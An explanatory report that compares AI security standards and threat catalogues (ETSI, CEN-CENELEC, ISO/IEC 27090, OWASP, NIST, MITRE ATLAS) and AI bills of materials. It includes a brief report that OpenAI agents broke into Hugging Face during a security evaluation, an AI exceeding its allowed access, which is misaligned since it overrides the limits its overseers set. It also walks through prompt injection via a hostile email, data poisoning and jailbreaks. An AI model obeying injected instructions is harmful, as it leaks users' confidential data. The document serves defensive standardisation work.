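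ETSI's most distinctive measure is record-keeping. It reasons that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording the web address and the time of collection. If researchers later report that someone tampered with a site between 1 and 5 March, a developer can use these records to find any data copied from it in that period.

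This partly fills a gap that Bezombes and colleagues had found. They thought that existing quality standards could deal to some extent with poisoning, which is a form of data manipulation, but that the traceability of data and AI components was largely unaddressed.

The definitions of poisoning also differ. For ETSI, data poisoning means putting malicious data into training datasets. CEN-CENELEC adapts its definition from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on threats to AI, and also covers data that a system uses or retrieves while running. Suppose the recruitment software looks up old job descriptions whenever it ranks applicants, and an attacker alters one of them. This is data poisoning under the CEN-CENELEC draft but not under ETSI's definition, because the training data is untouched. The company may still have to check the altered file under ETSI's general provision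 on data and inputs.

CEN-CENELEC also treats model poisoning separately, with its own five steps. ETSI handles tampered components mostly as a supply-chain problem. Developers and operators have to assess the risks of poorly documented models and run their own evaluations of any released model they intend to use. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a recipient check that a component is authentic. A recipient can use a hash to detect changes made to a model after its release, but not poisoning that happened before the developer computed the hash.

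### How much contact the committees have

ETSI says it has a "mode-4" agreement with JTC 21 that lets experts from each body attend the other's related meetings. It is unclear how often they do.

Some national bodies also had a say in both standards. BSI was among the organisations consulted on EN 304 223, and as a member of CEN it could comment on prEN 18282 as well. A national body that disliked the duplication could therefore object during both processes.

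Direct references are harder to find. None of the 25 references in EN 304 223 is to a CEN-CENELEC document, understandably, because prEN 18282 had not yet reached public enquiry. By May 2026, ETSI's standard had been out for five months, so CEN-CENELEC had less reason not to cite it. Its draft has no normative references, but it has an annex on related standards, where a mention of ETSI's work would help readers.

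The two texts are also connected indirectly. Both use the same definition of "inference", which CEN-CENELEC credits to ISO/IEC 22989. ETSI refers to the OWASP AI Exchange, a volunteer guide, under ten of its 13 principles. The guide's founder, Rob van der Veer, has also worked on the CEN-CENELEC draft. So some of the same ideas have probably reached both committees through third parties.

The two standards draw on common sources but do not share a vocabulary. EN 304 223 defines an AI system much as ISO/IEC does, while CEN-CENELEC uses the AI Act's definition with minor edits. ETSI's comparison of May 2025 also used the AI Act's definition, seven months before ETSI adopted EN 304 223.

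JTC 21 is preparing a guide to how its standards fit together and support the AI Act, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). A company that also uses EN 304 223 would benefit from a similar guide covering both committees' standards.

### Why each side wanted its own text

Hall presents EN 304 223 as a common baseline that organisations can use in policies, contracts and audits. It applies to a shop's chatbot as well as to a medical device, and customers can already ask for it. The British government also wanted international alignment, and a text tied to the wording of one EU law would be less useful for that. ETSI shares this aim and wants European standards to be adopted worldwide.

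ETSI also had a procedural reason, since the Commission had not asked it for a harmonised standard. In May 2025 ETSI said it had not started any projects specifically to answer the AI Act request, and it offered to help the bodies that had. It also suggested its specification could support the AI Act's voluntary codes of conduct.

CEN and CENELEC's reason was the request itself. Their text has to match the legal requirements closely enough for the Commission to attach a presumption of conformity to it, and a baseline for every kind of organisation would leave too much unspecified. They also needed it to fit with the other standards for high-risk AI, so prEN 18282 leaves the risk management system to another standard.

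These reasons justify two documents better than they justify two vocabularies. JTC 21 had no ETSI specification to build on when it began its project in October 2024, but one had been available for more than a year by the time the enquiry opened. ETSI had noted that its documents were publicly available for JTC 21 to cite. CEN-CENELEC could have kept its legal structure and still explained where its terms differ from ETSI's, or pointed to EN 304 223 for some of the ordinary security measures that its own standard leaves out.

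## The OWASP AI Exchange and the ISO/IEC 27090 standard

The AI Exchange, the volunteer guide that ETSI's standard cites, has also supplied text to CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC. It belongs to OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Anyone can read the Exchange, copy it and propose changes. The committee behind ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on security threats to AI systems, drafts in private and sells the result. For a long time, the connection between the Exchange and the standard depended on one person, Rob van der Veer.

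### How the Exchange works

Van der Veer started the project in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", and it took its present name a year later. He is chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group (SIG), a Dutch consultancy that donated the initial framework of threats and controls, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us*.

The guide sorts attacks by where they happen: in the input to a model, during development, or in the running system. It explains countermeasures for each and links to further reading. It covers rule-based software as well as machine learning, so a bank with a hand-written payment filter could use it. SANS Institute's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025), a July announcement by a security training organisation that works with the project, gave the guide's length as 200 pages. The OWASP AI Exchange now gives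 it as 384.

Every page has an edit link to GitHub, the code-sharing site, where readers can propose new wording. Applicants who want to become authors are screened and then work in a closed discussion channel. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* puts the authors' group at more than 170 experts, but the project's public contributor list has only 83 people, from 25 countries. Some authors may not have added themselves to the list, or may have written little. Contributors should not promote commercial tools, and must disclose their links to anything they cite and any substantial use of AI. Van der Veer is still the lead editor.

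The authors have waived copyright in the text under the CC0 licence, so anyone may reuse it without permission or credit. A standards committee can therefore copy a paragraph from the Exchange into a draft and sell the finished document. This fits the aim stated in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter*, "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The project's website, however, calls the guide "effectively and informally" the standard in AI security.

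### Why OWASP has two AI projects

OWASP's other large AI effort, the GenAI Security Project, covers only generative AI and the agents built on it. It publishes a growing collection of separate documents, including the Top 10 list of risks for applications that use language models, which it updated in September (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). It's also a bigger organisation, with hundreds of volunteers and thousands of contributors, according to SC Media's *How OWASP's GenAI Security Project keeps up*.

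The Exchange and the GenAI project publish in incompatible ways. The Exchange's charter calls for a single coherent publication and warns against a set of separate ones, whereas the GenAI project has eight initiatives that can each publish when ready. A merger would force one project to give up its way of working. The two also serve different readers. A manager who wants to know the main dangers in ten minutes can read the Top 10, while an engineer who has to protect a fraud detector needs the Exchange.

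The Exchange and the OWASP GenAI Security Project still duplicate some work. Both cover agents and testing. The Exchange plans to match its content to frameworks from NIST, MITRE and ETSI in 2026, and in September the GenAI project released its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which covers 25 frameworks. But the Exchange refers readers to the GenAI project's documents where those have more detail, and its contributors maintain the references to the Top 10.

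### Four years from proposal to publication

The 27090 project began on 15 September 2022, a few weeks before van der Veer launched the guide and eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT (ISO/IEC, 2025). A draft was ready for the national bodies in April 2025, and their ballot had closed by 10 July. The committee then spent eight months on comments and changes. The final draft entered the approval stage on 12 March 2026, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 14 October (ISO/IEC, 2026).

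That is 49 months in all, of which the fixed voting and comment periods account for less than a fifth. The longest stretch by far was the 31 months before the draft ballot, when experts wrote and debated the text. The committee took almost 42 months to reach the approval stage, so it would have needed an extension under the deadline that ISO announced in May 2026.

The standard gives guidance rather than requirements. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a summary on a website about the ISO 27000 standards, reports that it covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. Each entry describes the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex shows which assets and stages of a system's life each attack affects, and another covers federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data.

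IsecT complained in a June 2026 post, *AI security standard 27090*, that the text pays too little attention to accidents, design flaws and insiders. Accidents and design flaws are outside AI security as Lin and colleagues define it, so leaving them to other standards is reasonable. The complaint about insiders is more serious, because an employee who copies a model's weights is also an attacker.

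### The security committee and the AI committee

The standard comes from the working group on security controls and services (working group 4) of SC 27, the information security committee. Newcomers tend to look first at SC 42, a committee that the European Commission says ISO and IEC created in response to demand for a coherent set of AI standards.

SC 42 writes general AI standards, including ISO/IEC 22989 on vocabulary, ISO/IEC 5338 on the system life cycle, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks (ISO/IEC, 2023). SC 27 handles security and privacy, and is also preparing ISO/IEC 27091, a companion standard on AI privacy. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 27001, another SC 27 standard, can treat 27090 as an addition to a system they know.

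This division only works if SC 27 uses SC 42's concepts, and it seems to. According to IsecT, 27090 draws on SC 42's vocabulary and life cycle, and on its standards for managing and governing AI. The risk is that SC 27 lacks technical knowledge of attacks on AI, because experts in access control may know little about how to poison a training set. Outside specialists can supply that knowledge.

### How OWASP got a seat

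Van der Veer was one of those specialists, and at first he took part as an individual. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to the foundation's board, van der Veer (2024) wrote that OWASP's influence on the European AI Act standard and on 27090 "depended completely on my personal involvement". He represented the Netherlands in the CEN-CENELEC working group and brought OWASP material with him. Some participants questioned OWASP's status and didn't always take the organisation seriously, because it was not an official standards body.

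OWASP applied for a formal liaison in January 2024, and the European countries approved it in a six-week vote. The foundation pays about $700 a year for each working group it joins, which lets it see the group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings. Van der Veer told the board that the group would no longer see the material as something "Rob and his team" had prepared, and that OWASP could send other people in his place.

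The agreement he described is with CEN and CENELEC, not with ISO/IEC, although in its publicity OWASP often credits one "official liaison partnership" with contributions to both. OWASP's contributions reached ISO/IEC less directly, through the CEN-CENELEC group, which coordinates with the people working on 27090, and through van der Veer, who is also a member of the ISO/IEC working group.

### How much of the text survived

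The Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, but the complete April 2025 draft has only 46 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Even if the draft contained nothing else, the committee would have had to cut or condense the Exchange's material by about a third. The reduction was probably larger, since the draft must also contain definitions, references and other people's contributions. This is a rough estimate because page sizes differ.

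The page counts for the European draft, prEN 18282, have the same problem. The OWASP AI Exchange reported contributing 50 pages in August 2025 and now reports 70, but the German edition of the whole draft has 57 pages.

In slides for an ITU event, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, van der Veer (2024) had earlier made the stronger claim that CEN-CENELEC had adopted content from the Exchange "verbatim". The slides date from February 2024, eight months before the project formally started and 27 months before the public enquiry. The claim may well have been true of an early text, but the committee had plenty of time to rewrite it.

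A year later, van der Veer (2025) told the board in *OWASP's role in standardization* that OWASP had successfully contributed the Exchange's framework to both standards. He proposed a publicity campaign in the same message, which isn't improper but is a reason to look for evidence from someone else.

There isn't much public evidence that the standards reused text from the OWASP AI Exchange. IsecT's summary of the published ISO/IEC 27090 doesn't mention OWASP, and the foreword to prEN 18282 names only CEN-CENELEC's own committee and working group. These omissions don't prove much, because formal standards seldom credit individual contributors. The Exchange's licence also lets anyone reuse its text without credit, which makes reuse hard to trace.

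Eight threats in Van der Veer's February 2024 slides also appear in IsecT's account of 27090: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft, prompt injection and output injection, in which a model's answer carries an attack, such as malicious code that another program then runs. Most of these were common terms in research papers, so a committee working alone would probably have listed them too. Output injection is slightly better evidence of a link, because fewer lists treat it as a separate threat.

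A buyer of the standard could test the claim properly by comparing the standard with the Exchange as it stood before April 2025, since GitHub keeps dated versions. Later versions would be misleading because the volunteers have been moving material from their AI Act work back into the Exchange.

The Exchange probably contributed substantially to both texts. According to the Exchange, the EU member states elected its founder as co-editor of the European standard, which they would have had little reason to do if his material had been useless. It is unknown how many of the 140 pages reached readers.

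### One person in several roles

By 2026 van der Veer had the following roles, among others:

- founder and lead editor of the AI Exchange
- OWASP's official liaison to CEN-CENELEC, according to a speaker biography from OWASP Global AppSec EU
- co-editor in the CEN-CENELEC group that receives OWASP's contributions
- member of the ISO/IEC working group on 27090 and 27091
- lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, the SC 42 life-cycle standard that 27090 draws on
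- chief AI officer at SIG

He also led the April 2026 meeting that started MOSAIC, an effort to coordinate AI security groups.

A person in this position can pass information between committees much faster than official letters can. ETSI's AI security committee took three months to answer the ITU's letters of December 2025. Someone who attends both meetings can point out a conflicting definition the same afternoon and explain why one group chose its wording, which rarely fits in a letter.

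But the link disappears if that person changes jobs or runs out of time. In July 2024 OWASP's board wanted a project to coordinate its relations with standards bodies, and van der Veer asked not to be part of it. He was already attending two standards groups, running the Exchange and coordinating 50 experts. The liaison has since made OWASP less dependent on him. The Exchange credits 17 contributors with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026, including people from OpenAI, UBS and BNP Paribas.

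Accountability is harder to fix. As liaison, van der Veer submits text on behalf of OWASP, and as co-editor he helps decide how the draft incorporates it. His employer advises companies on AI and security, so it could benefit if a standard follows a framework that its staff know well. There is no sign that he has abused any of these roles, and he lists them in his biographies. National bodies also vote on the final text, but they may not know who supplied the wording. Committees could deal with much of this by publishing a list of outside contributions with each draft.

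Shared authorship also makes agreement between documents less informative. The Exchange says it represents "the consensus on AI security and privacy", and cites its role in international standards as support. A company that finds the same list of threats in the Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 may conclude that three groups of experts compiled it independently, when all three lists may derive partly from the framework that SIG donated. A shared vocabulary helps the company, but if the original framework omitted an attack, the other texts could easily have omitted it too.

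### What readers pay, and how long they wait

The prices below include German VAT where it applies.

| | Length | Price | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | 384 pages | Free | Edited continuously |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 16 pages | Free from ETSI | December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 46 pages (April 2025 draft) | €76.70 for that draft; from €233.60 for the final draft | Published October 2026 |
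| prEN 18282 | 57 pages | From €149.80 | Draft, May 2026 |

The final draft of 27090 and the European draft together cost €383.40, which is little for a bank but might matter to a volunteer who wants to check them for errors. Prices also vary by edition. DIN's shop sells a British comment version of the April 2025 text, listed under ISO/IEC (2025), for €25.70, a third of its price for ISO's own version. Companies rarely need just one standard, and the others add to the total. The 31-page draft on AI privacy costs another 67 Swiss francs, and one reseller charges €156.09 for SC 42's guidance on AI risk.

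ISO argues that selling standards helps it and its members pay to develop and maintain them, and helps keep the process impartial. Running meetings and ballots across dozens of countries does cost money. The argument is weaker for the text itself, because ISO doesn't pay the experts who write it, and some of this text apparently came from volunteers who had already published it for free. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC reserves the right to exploit its drafts for its national members, so free access would hurt the national bodies' budgets most.

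ETSI can give its standards away because its members pay yearly contributions. The Exchange relies on unpaid authors, many of them employed in the industry, and has a team that looks for sponsors. Members, employers and sponsors all have an interest in what the documents say, so a free document is not necessarily more independent than one that readers pay for.

The formal bodies have a better case for moving slowly. IsecT, which is often harshly critical of ISO's procedures, says a standard usually takes three years or more because it is hard to get everyone involved to agree on something worthwhile. National bodies need time to consult companies and experts at home, and objectors need time to make their case. The CEN-CENELEC draft also had to be available in English, French and German. These steps give a standard much of the authority that legislators and buyers want from it.

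The text of ISO/IEC 27090 started to go out of date before anyone could buy it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and the evaluator METR investigated the incident in August. One of the OWASP AI Exchange's contributors has already used the break-in as an example in the guide's advice on isolating agents. ISO/IEC 27090 came out three months after the break-in, but its final draft had been in the approval stage since March.

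The Exchange is edited continuously, which is a problem for anyone who needs a fixed text. A reader who follows ETSI's reference to the Exchange today finds a different document from the one the drafters used. A contract that requires a supplier to follow "the AI Exchange" would have the same problem, because its meaning could change at any time. The parties could instead name a dated copy, such as the 321-page snapshot that the OWASP AI Exchange (2026) generated on 21 April, and agree when to replace it.

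## One attack in four threat catalogues

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places hostile instructions in text that an AI model reads. Suppose a company's AI assistant can read and send email. An outsider sends a message telling it to forward confidential files. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail, it reads the message and forwards the files. The outsider doesn't need a password or an ordinary software bug, because a language model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel and can't reliably tell them apart.

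NIST, MITRE, OWASP and ETSI each publish a catalogue of threats to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy, also known as AI 100-2, classifies attacks and defences from the research literature. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods with case studies. Cunningham (2026) described its expansion in May. OWASP's Top 10 ranks the main risks for applications that use large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August, though it announced the list more widely in September. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), or TS 104 050, is a vocabulary that also records how its concepts are related.

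| | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 | ETSI TS 104 050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Direct and indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) | No entry; the closest is evasion |
| Definition | An attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt | Malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways | Input that alters a model's intended behaviour | An input designed to make the model's output incorrect |
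| Place in the hierarchy | Under generative AI, once for each goal it can serve | A technique for one stage of an attack, with direct, indirect and triggered forms | First of ten ranked risks | One of three classes: making a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing |
| Recommended response | Training, filters and monitoring, plus designs that assume some attacks will succeed | A list of mitigations, including logging | Enforceable limits on what a fooled model can access, decide and do | Left to a separate report, TR 104 222 |
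| Intended reader | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Researchers and security teams | Developers, architects, security teams and their managers | Experienced professionals, especially those who write standards |

### What each entry is for

NIST classifies attacks partly by the attacker's access and goals. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user. In indirect prompt injection, as in the email example, the attacker controls something the model reads, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues list the indirect kind under three goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output and obtaining private information. They list the direct kind under the same three goals and a fourth, misuse, in which a user gets the model to produce something its owner has forbidden. Prompt injection therefore has seven entries in their index.

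They also describe many defences, such as training a model to trust some instructions more than others, or removing instructions from outside text. Because none gives full protection, they suggest that designers assume attacks are possible. For example, the company could use one model to read outside mail and give only another model permission to send messages.

MITRE sorts methods by the stage of an attack. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, there are 16 stages, or "tactics", from reconnaissance to final impact. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the data, puts prompt injection under "Execution". MITRE lists writing and testing the hostile text as a separate technique, *LLM Prompt Crafting*. A security team can therefore describe the email attack as a sequence of steps and look for ways to interrupt each one.

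MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. The lowest grade in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) is "feasible", which means that the technique has worked in a research setting. PromptRiskDB gives prompt injection the top grade, "realized", which means that someone has used it in a real attack. One of MITRE's case studies from 2023 involves ChatGPT plugins, which let the chatbot read websites. An attacker could use a malicious site to take over a user's chat session and steal the conversation history.

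MITRE's suggested mitigations are often less specific than NIST's. They include keeping logs and giving generative models guidelines to follow. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) recommends testing those guidelines automatically during development, since a guideline is only useful if the model follows it under attack.

OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of its list. For the 2026 edition, it also used incident records for the first time. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners counted for about 75 per cent of the ranking and the incidents for 25 per cent.

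The top ranking rests mainly on the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few recorded incidents involved the attack. The list's account of the vote and the data, quoted by Invicti (2026), says that "those disagreements taught us more than the agreements did". The voters may still be right, because a victim might never discover why an assistant forwarded a file, and public databases miss incidents that nobody reports. But the ranking doesn't tell developers how often attacks happen.

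In the September announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the clearest match between votes and incidents is on excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than it needs. Zenity also helped MITRE write the ATLAS techniques on AI agents, so the two catalogues share at least one contributor.

ETSI does not list prompt injection among its defined terms or clause headings. The nearest match is its class "do", which covers an attacker who controls the input but not the model. ETSI equates this class with evasion and gives the example of a malware author who alters a program so that an AI scanner classifies it as harmless. The email attack fits only partly, because the assistant does something wrong but the attacker's aim is to make it reveal files, and "reveal" is a separate class.

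### Differences with a reason, and accidents

NIST, MITRE and OWASP put prompt injection in different places because one structure could not serve all their readers well. A researcher who studies privacy needs all the attacks that can expose private data, so NIST repeats an attack under each goal it serves. A security team investigating a break-in needs to know what probably happened before and after each step, so MITRE arranges techniques by stage. A developer with a week to improve an application needs to know where to start, so OWASP ranks the risks and keeps the list to ten.

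Standards writers want terms that will outlast any particular attack, and ETSI's general classes, "do, learn, reveal", apply to an image classifier as well as to a chatbot. ETSI also argues that a simple tree of threats handles composite attacks badly, because one attack often depends on another, and that an ontology can record that dependence. An ontology would suit prompt injection, where a false instruction leads to a leak. But neither reason explains why ETSI's specification, published in March 2025, does not name prompt injection, the best-known attack on language models. The specification extends an older report by ETSI's first AI security group, so the omission is probably inherited.

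ETSI's reference list supports that explanation. It includes fiction by Philip K. Dick and Isaac Asimov, but not NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS or OWASP's Top 10. This insularity was limited, though, because ETSI cited NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS in its baseline security standard nine months later.

Other differences look like accidents of separate drafting. The most confusing one concerns jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to ignore restrictions on its output. NIST classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", which it counts as prompt injection only if the attack exploits the way untrusted text is joined to a more trusted party's prompt. MITRE's *Direct* entry, on direct prompt injection, covers any case in which a user injects a prompt to generate harmful content, and neither this broader definition nor NIST's narrower one follows from the purpose of its catalogue.

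NIST isn't consistent on this point either. Its index calls NISTAML.018 "Prompt Injection", but the chapter with that code is titled "Direct Prompting Attacks" and covers jailbreaks of every kind. The glossary restricts jailbreaks to direct attacks, but the chapter on indirect injection lists jailbreaking as one of the techniques.

The catalogues also classify prompt injection differently. NIST defines it as an attack and MITRE as a technique. OWASP's 2025 edition, as quoted in *OWASP LLM01:2025*, describes it as a vulnerability that occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways". That wording doesn't require an attacker. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* describes the 2026 entry in similar terms.

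ETSI's ontology is useful here, even though it has no entry for prompt injection. It describes a threat agent who uses an attack to exploit a vulnerability, meaning a weak point in the system. In this case, the outsider is the threat agent, the hostile email is the attack, and the vulnerability is that the model reads instructions and data through one channel. OWASP and NIST apply the name "prompt injection" to different parts of this model. An application can have the vulnerability for years without being attacked, so a company that counts vulnerabilities will get a different total from one that counts attacks.

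New catalogues add to the problem. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) criticises a fragmented field in which ATLAS, NIST and OWASP each cover only part of the subject, then adds another taxonomy, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Only Cisco's own framework gets a "yes" in every row of the report's coverage comparison. The report files direct prompt injection under "Goal Hijacking", but acknowledges that techniques often support several objectives.

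### How a crosswalk works

People who use several catalogues can consult a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one catalogue with related items in another framework. A careful editor records the edition of each text, the reason for each match, and whether the two items mean the same thing or only overlap. Many published crosswalks leave out some of these details, so a row may show that two items are related but not how closely.

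The largest recent example is OWASP's GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk of 1 September 2026. OWASP says it matches 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO. A company can use it to find controls for a particular risk, or to find risks that its controls don't address. An earlier release, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, covered three lists and 17 frameworks, and the editors quickly added more frameworks.

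The Top 10 also has its own mappings, which OWASP says cover frameworks including NIST, ATLAS and CWE (a catalogue of common software weaknesses). OWASP therefore has to keep two sets of mappings consistent with each other.

OpenCRE is an open-source project that links sections of security standards to a common hub of shared requirements, so a reader can go from a section of one standard to related sections of others. Van der Veer also has a role in the OWASP AI Exchange, which calls him its "founding father".

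Matching 25 frameworks to a common list, or hub, takes 25 tables, whereas matching them directly to one another would take 300, one for each pair. OWASP's crosswalk also avoids pairwise tables by using its own list of vulnerabilities as the hub. But two items that match the same hub entry may not match each other. For example, keeping logs and restricting a model's permissions both help against prompt injection, but logs help the company find out how the files got out, while restricted permissions might have prevented the leak.

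### Checking one match by hand

OWASP's LLM01, MITRE's AML.T0051 and an entry in NIST's glossary all have the name "prompt injection", so they are the obvious entries to match. The table below tests these matches by applying the definitions to four situations, using OWASP's 2025 wording.

| Situation | OWASP | MITRE | NIST's glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hides an instruction in an email that an assistant reads | Yes | Yes, indirect | Yes, indirect |
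| A user's text overrides the developer's instructions | Yes | Yes, direct | Yes, direct |
| A model has no developer's instructions, and a user talks it into a forbidden answer | Yes | Yes, direct | No, only a jailbreak |
| An employee pastes in a harmless document, and the model mistakes a sentence for an order | Yes | No, nobody is attacking | No, nobody is attacking |

The catalogues' entries match for the situations that worry companies most. MITRE's *Indirect* entry, which covers hostile text from databases or websites, is very close to NIST's definition of an indirect attack. A team looking for advice on the email attack can safely go from the entry in any one catalogue to the matching entries in the others.

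An accurate label for the match in this row would be "overlaps" rather than "equals". MITRE has a separate technique for jailbreaks, so the third situation belongs in two places in ATLAS. The fourth is an accident, which would count as a safety problem under Lin and colleagues' distinction, but OWASP's wording includes it. If a company logged all four situations under LLM01 and then used the match to report its attacks to a customer that works with ATLAS, it would report one attack too many.

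### Three ways a crosswalk fails

One entry in a catalogue often matches several in another. OWASP has one entry for prompt injection, LLM01, while NIST's index lists seven places for it, and MITRE has three forms of it plus a separate technique for preparing the text. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 185 techniques. A company with a defence against one of them could mark LLM01 as covered and still be vulnerable to the rest. The error is hard to notice because every cell in the company's table is filled.

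The codes' meanings also change between editions. In OWASP's 2025 list, LLM06 meant excessive agency. ReversingLabs reports that this risk rose from sixth place to third in 2026, which pushed supply chain risks and poisoning down a place each. LLM06 now means unbounded consumption, in which an application uses computing resources without a proper limit. Someone who reads an old crosswalk alongside the new list could restrict a model's permissions and believe they had dealt with runaway costs. OWASP puts the year in its codes, as in "LLM06:2025", which prevents this mistake as long as people don't drop the year.

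OWASP's own crosswalk may have this problem. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* page describes the crosswalk group's work on the 2025 edition of the LLM list, which OWASP replaced four weeks before the September release. Users should check the year on each code before relying on a row.

MITRE's codes don't depend on rank, but its catalogue grows quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI counts 84 by that November. A crosswalk complete in September would have lacked at least 18 techniques two months later. NIST revises its taxonomy less often, but it restructured the section on generative AI between the January 2024 and March 2025 editions, according to Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems*. On its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST also reports an error on the page where the index of attacks begins,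 which it plans to fix in a future version. Until then, it is worth checking any codes copied from that index against the chapters.

Crosswalks can also equate unlike items. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that mapping cannot remove some differences between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act. The AI Act is binding law about particular systems and their providers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its work, and an auditor can certify that the organisation meets it. A table that puts a clause from each in the same row may lead readers to think that a certificate satisfies the law.

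This criticism matters less when both texts are lists of attacks, but OWASP's 25 frameworks include the AI Act, which is a law. A row could match prompt injection to Article 15, which covers inputs designed to make a model err. A company using that row would know which article to read, but not whether it complied with the article.

Such links can be unfinished even within a single organisation. MITRE runs a second catalogue, D3FEND, which covers defences and includes the ATLAS techniques. D3FEND's page for *LLM Prompt Injection*, MITRE's name for the attack, has no links to defences yet, and MITRE invites readers to contribute some.

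### Can a crosswalk replace agreement?

Supporters of crosswalks can argue that organisations don't need to agree on terms if someone translates between them. The four catalogues partly support this argument. Nobody would gain if MITRE abandoned its stages or OWASP stopped ranking risks, and a table lets readers move between the two without a committee having to agree on shared terms. OWASP's volunteers also didn't need consent from the owners of 25 frameworks, which could have taken years to obtain.

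The usual objection is the amount of maintenance work. Checking 51 vulnerabilities against 25 frameworks means 1,275 comparisons. At a rough estimate of ten minutes each, that would take about 212 hours, or more than five working weeks. When one outside framework changes, the editors have to redo 51 comparisons, which takes a little over a day. If each framework changed every two years, that would be about one such day a month. A new edition of OWASP's ten LLM risks affects 250 comparisons, or about 42 hours of work.

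A law probably takes more than ten minutes and a short checklist less, but the total seems manageable for a project with hundreds of volunteers. It would be a heavy burden for one person. *GenAI Security Crosswalk* names Guilherme Junior as the creator and leader of the work, so OWASP needs to make sure others can take it over.

The harder problem is that editors who map terms between catalogues have no authority over the catalogues themselves, so they can record a disagreement about what counts as an attack but can't settle it. If OWASP's editors match a jailbreak to NIST's "prompt injection", NIST is not bound by their reading, and another crosswalk may match it differently. Companies could then face several conflicting crosswalks as well as conflicting catalogues.

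Crosswalks therefore work well when catalogues are structured differently, but poorly when they define terms differently. NIST, MITRE and OWASP could make the crosswalks much more reliable by agreeing on whether every jailbreak is a prompt injection and whether a prompt injection requires an attacker. They could do this without rearranging their catalogues.

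## Open-source formats for listing and signing AI components

A person comparing two threat catalogues can cope with terms that only roughly match, but a program that looks for a model's licence under one label will find nothing if the file uses another. The developers who design popular file formats therefore have a good deal of influence, even without a standards body's approval.

Open-source developers have written formats for listing the components of an AI system and for signing a model so that recipients can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. There are two competing formats for listing components, while most of the work on signing has gone into one format.

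### What an AI bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, suggested 50 things to record, from a model's name to the hardware it runs on.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims letters. Six of the G7's elements might look like this in its file:

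| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System name | Claims Sorter |
| Model name | LetterReader |
| Model version | 2.3 |
| Model producer | Example Labs |
| Model hash value | 9f4c…07e1 (shortened) |
| Dataset name | Open Claims Letters |

If the insurer wrote the file in CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, it would also have to state the format's name and version, as Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires. A program needs both to interpret the rest of the file.

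If a researcher reports that someone planted false records in Open Claims Letters, the insurer can search its AI systems' files for that name. Even with 200 systems, it can find the affected ones in minutes, instead of asking 200 teams. It can also compute the hash of the model on its server and compare it with the hash listed in the file.

If Example Labs never disclosed its training data, the insurer's search finds no match, and the insurer may wrongly conclude that it is safe. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) addresses this by asking SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld.

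### SPDX and CycloneDX

Developers began the SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) format in 2010 to help check open-source licences, according to a history by the standards consortium OMG. CycloneDX followed in 2017 with a focus on application security, according to *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025).

| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Linux Foundation | OWASP |
| First version covering AI | 3.0, April 2024 | 1.5, 2023 |
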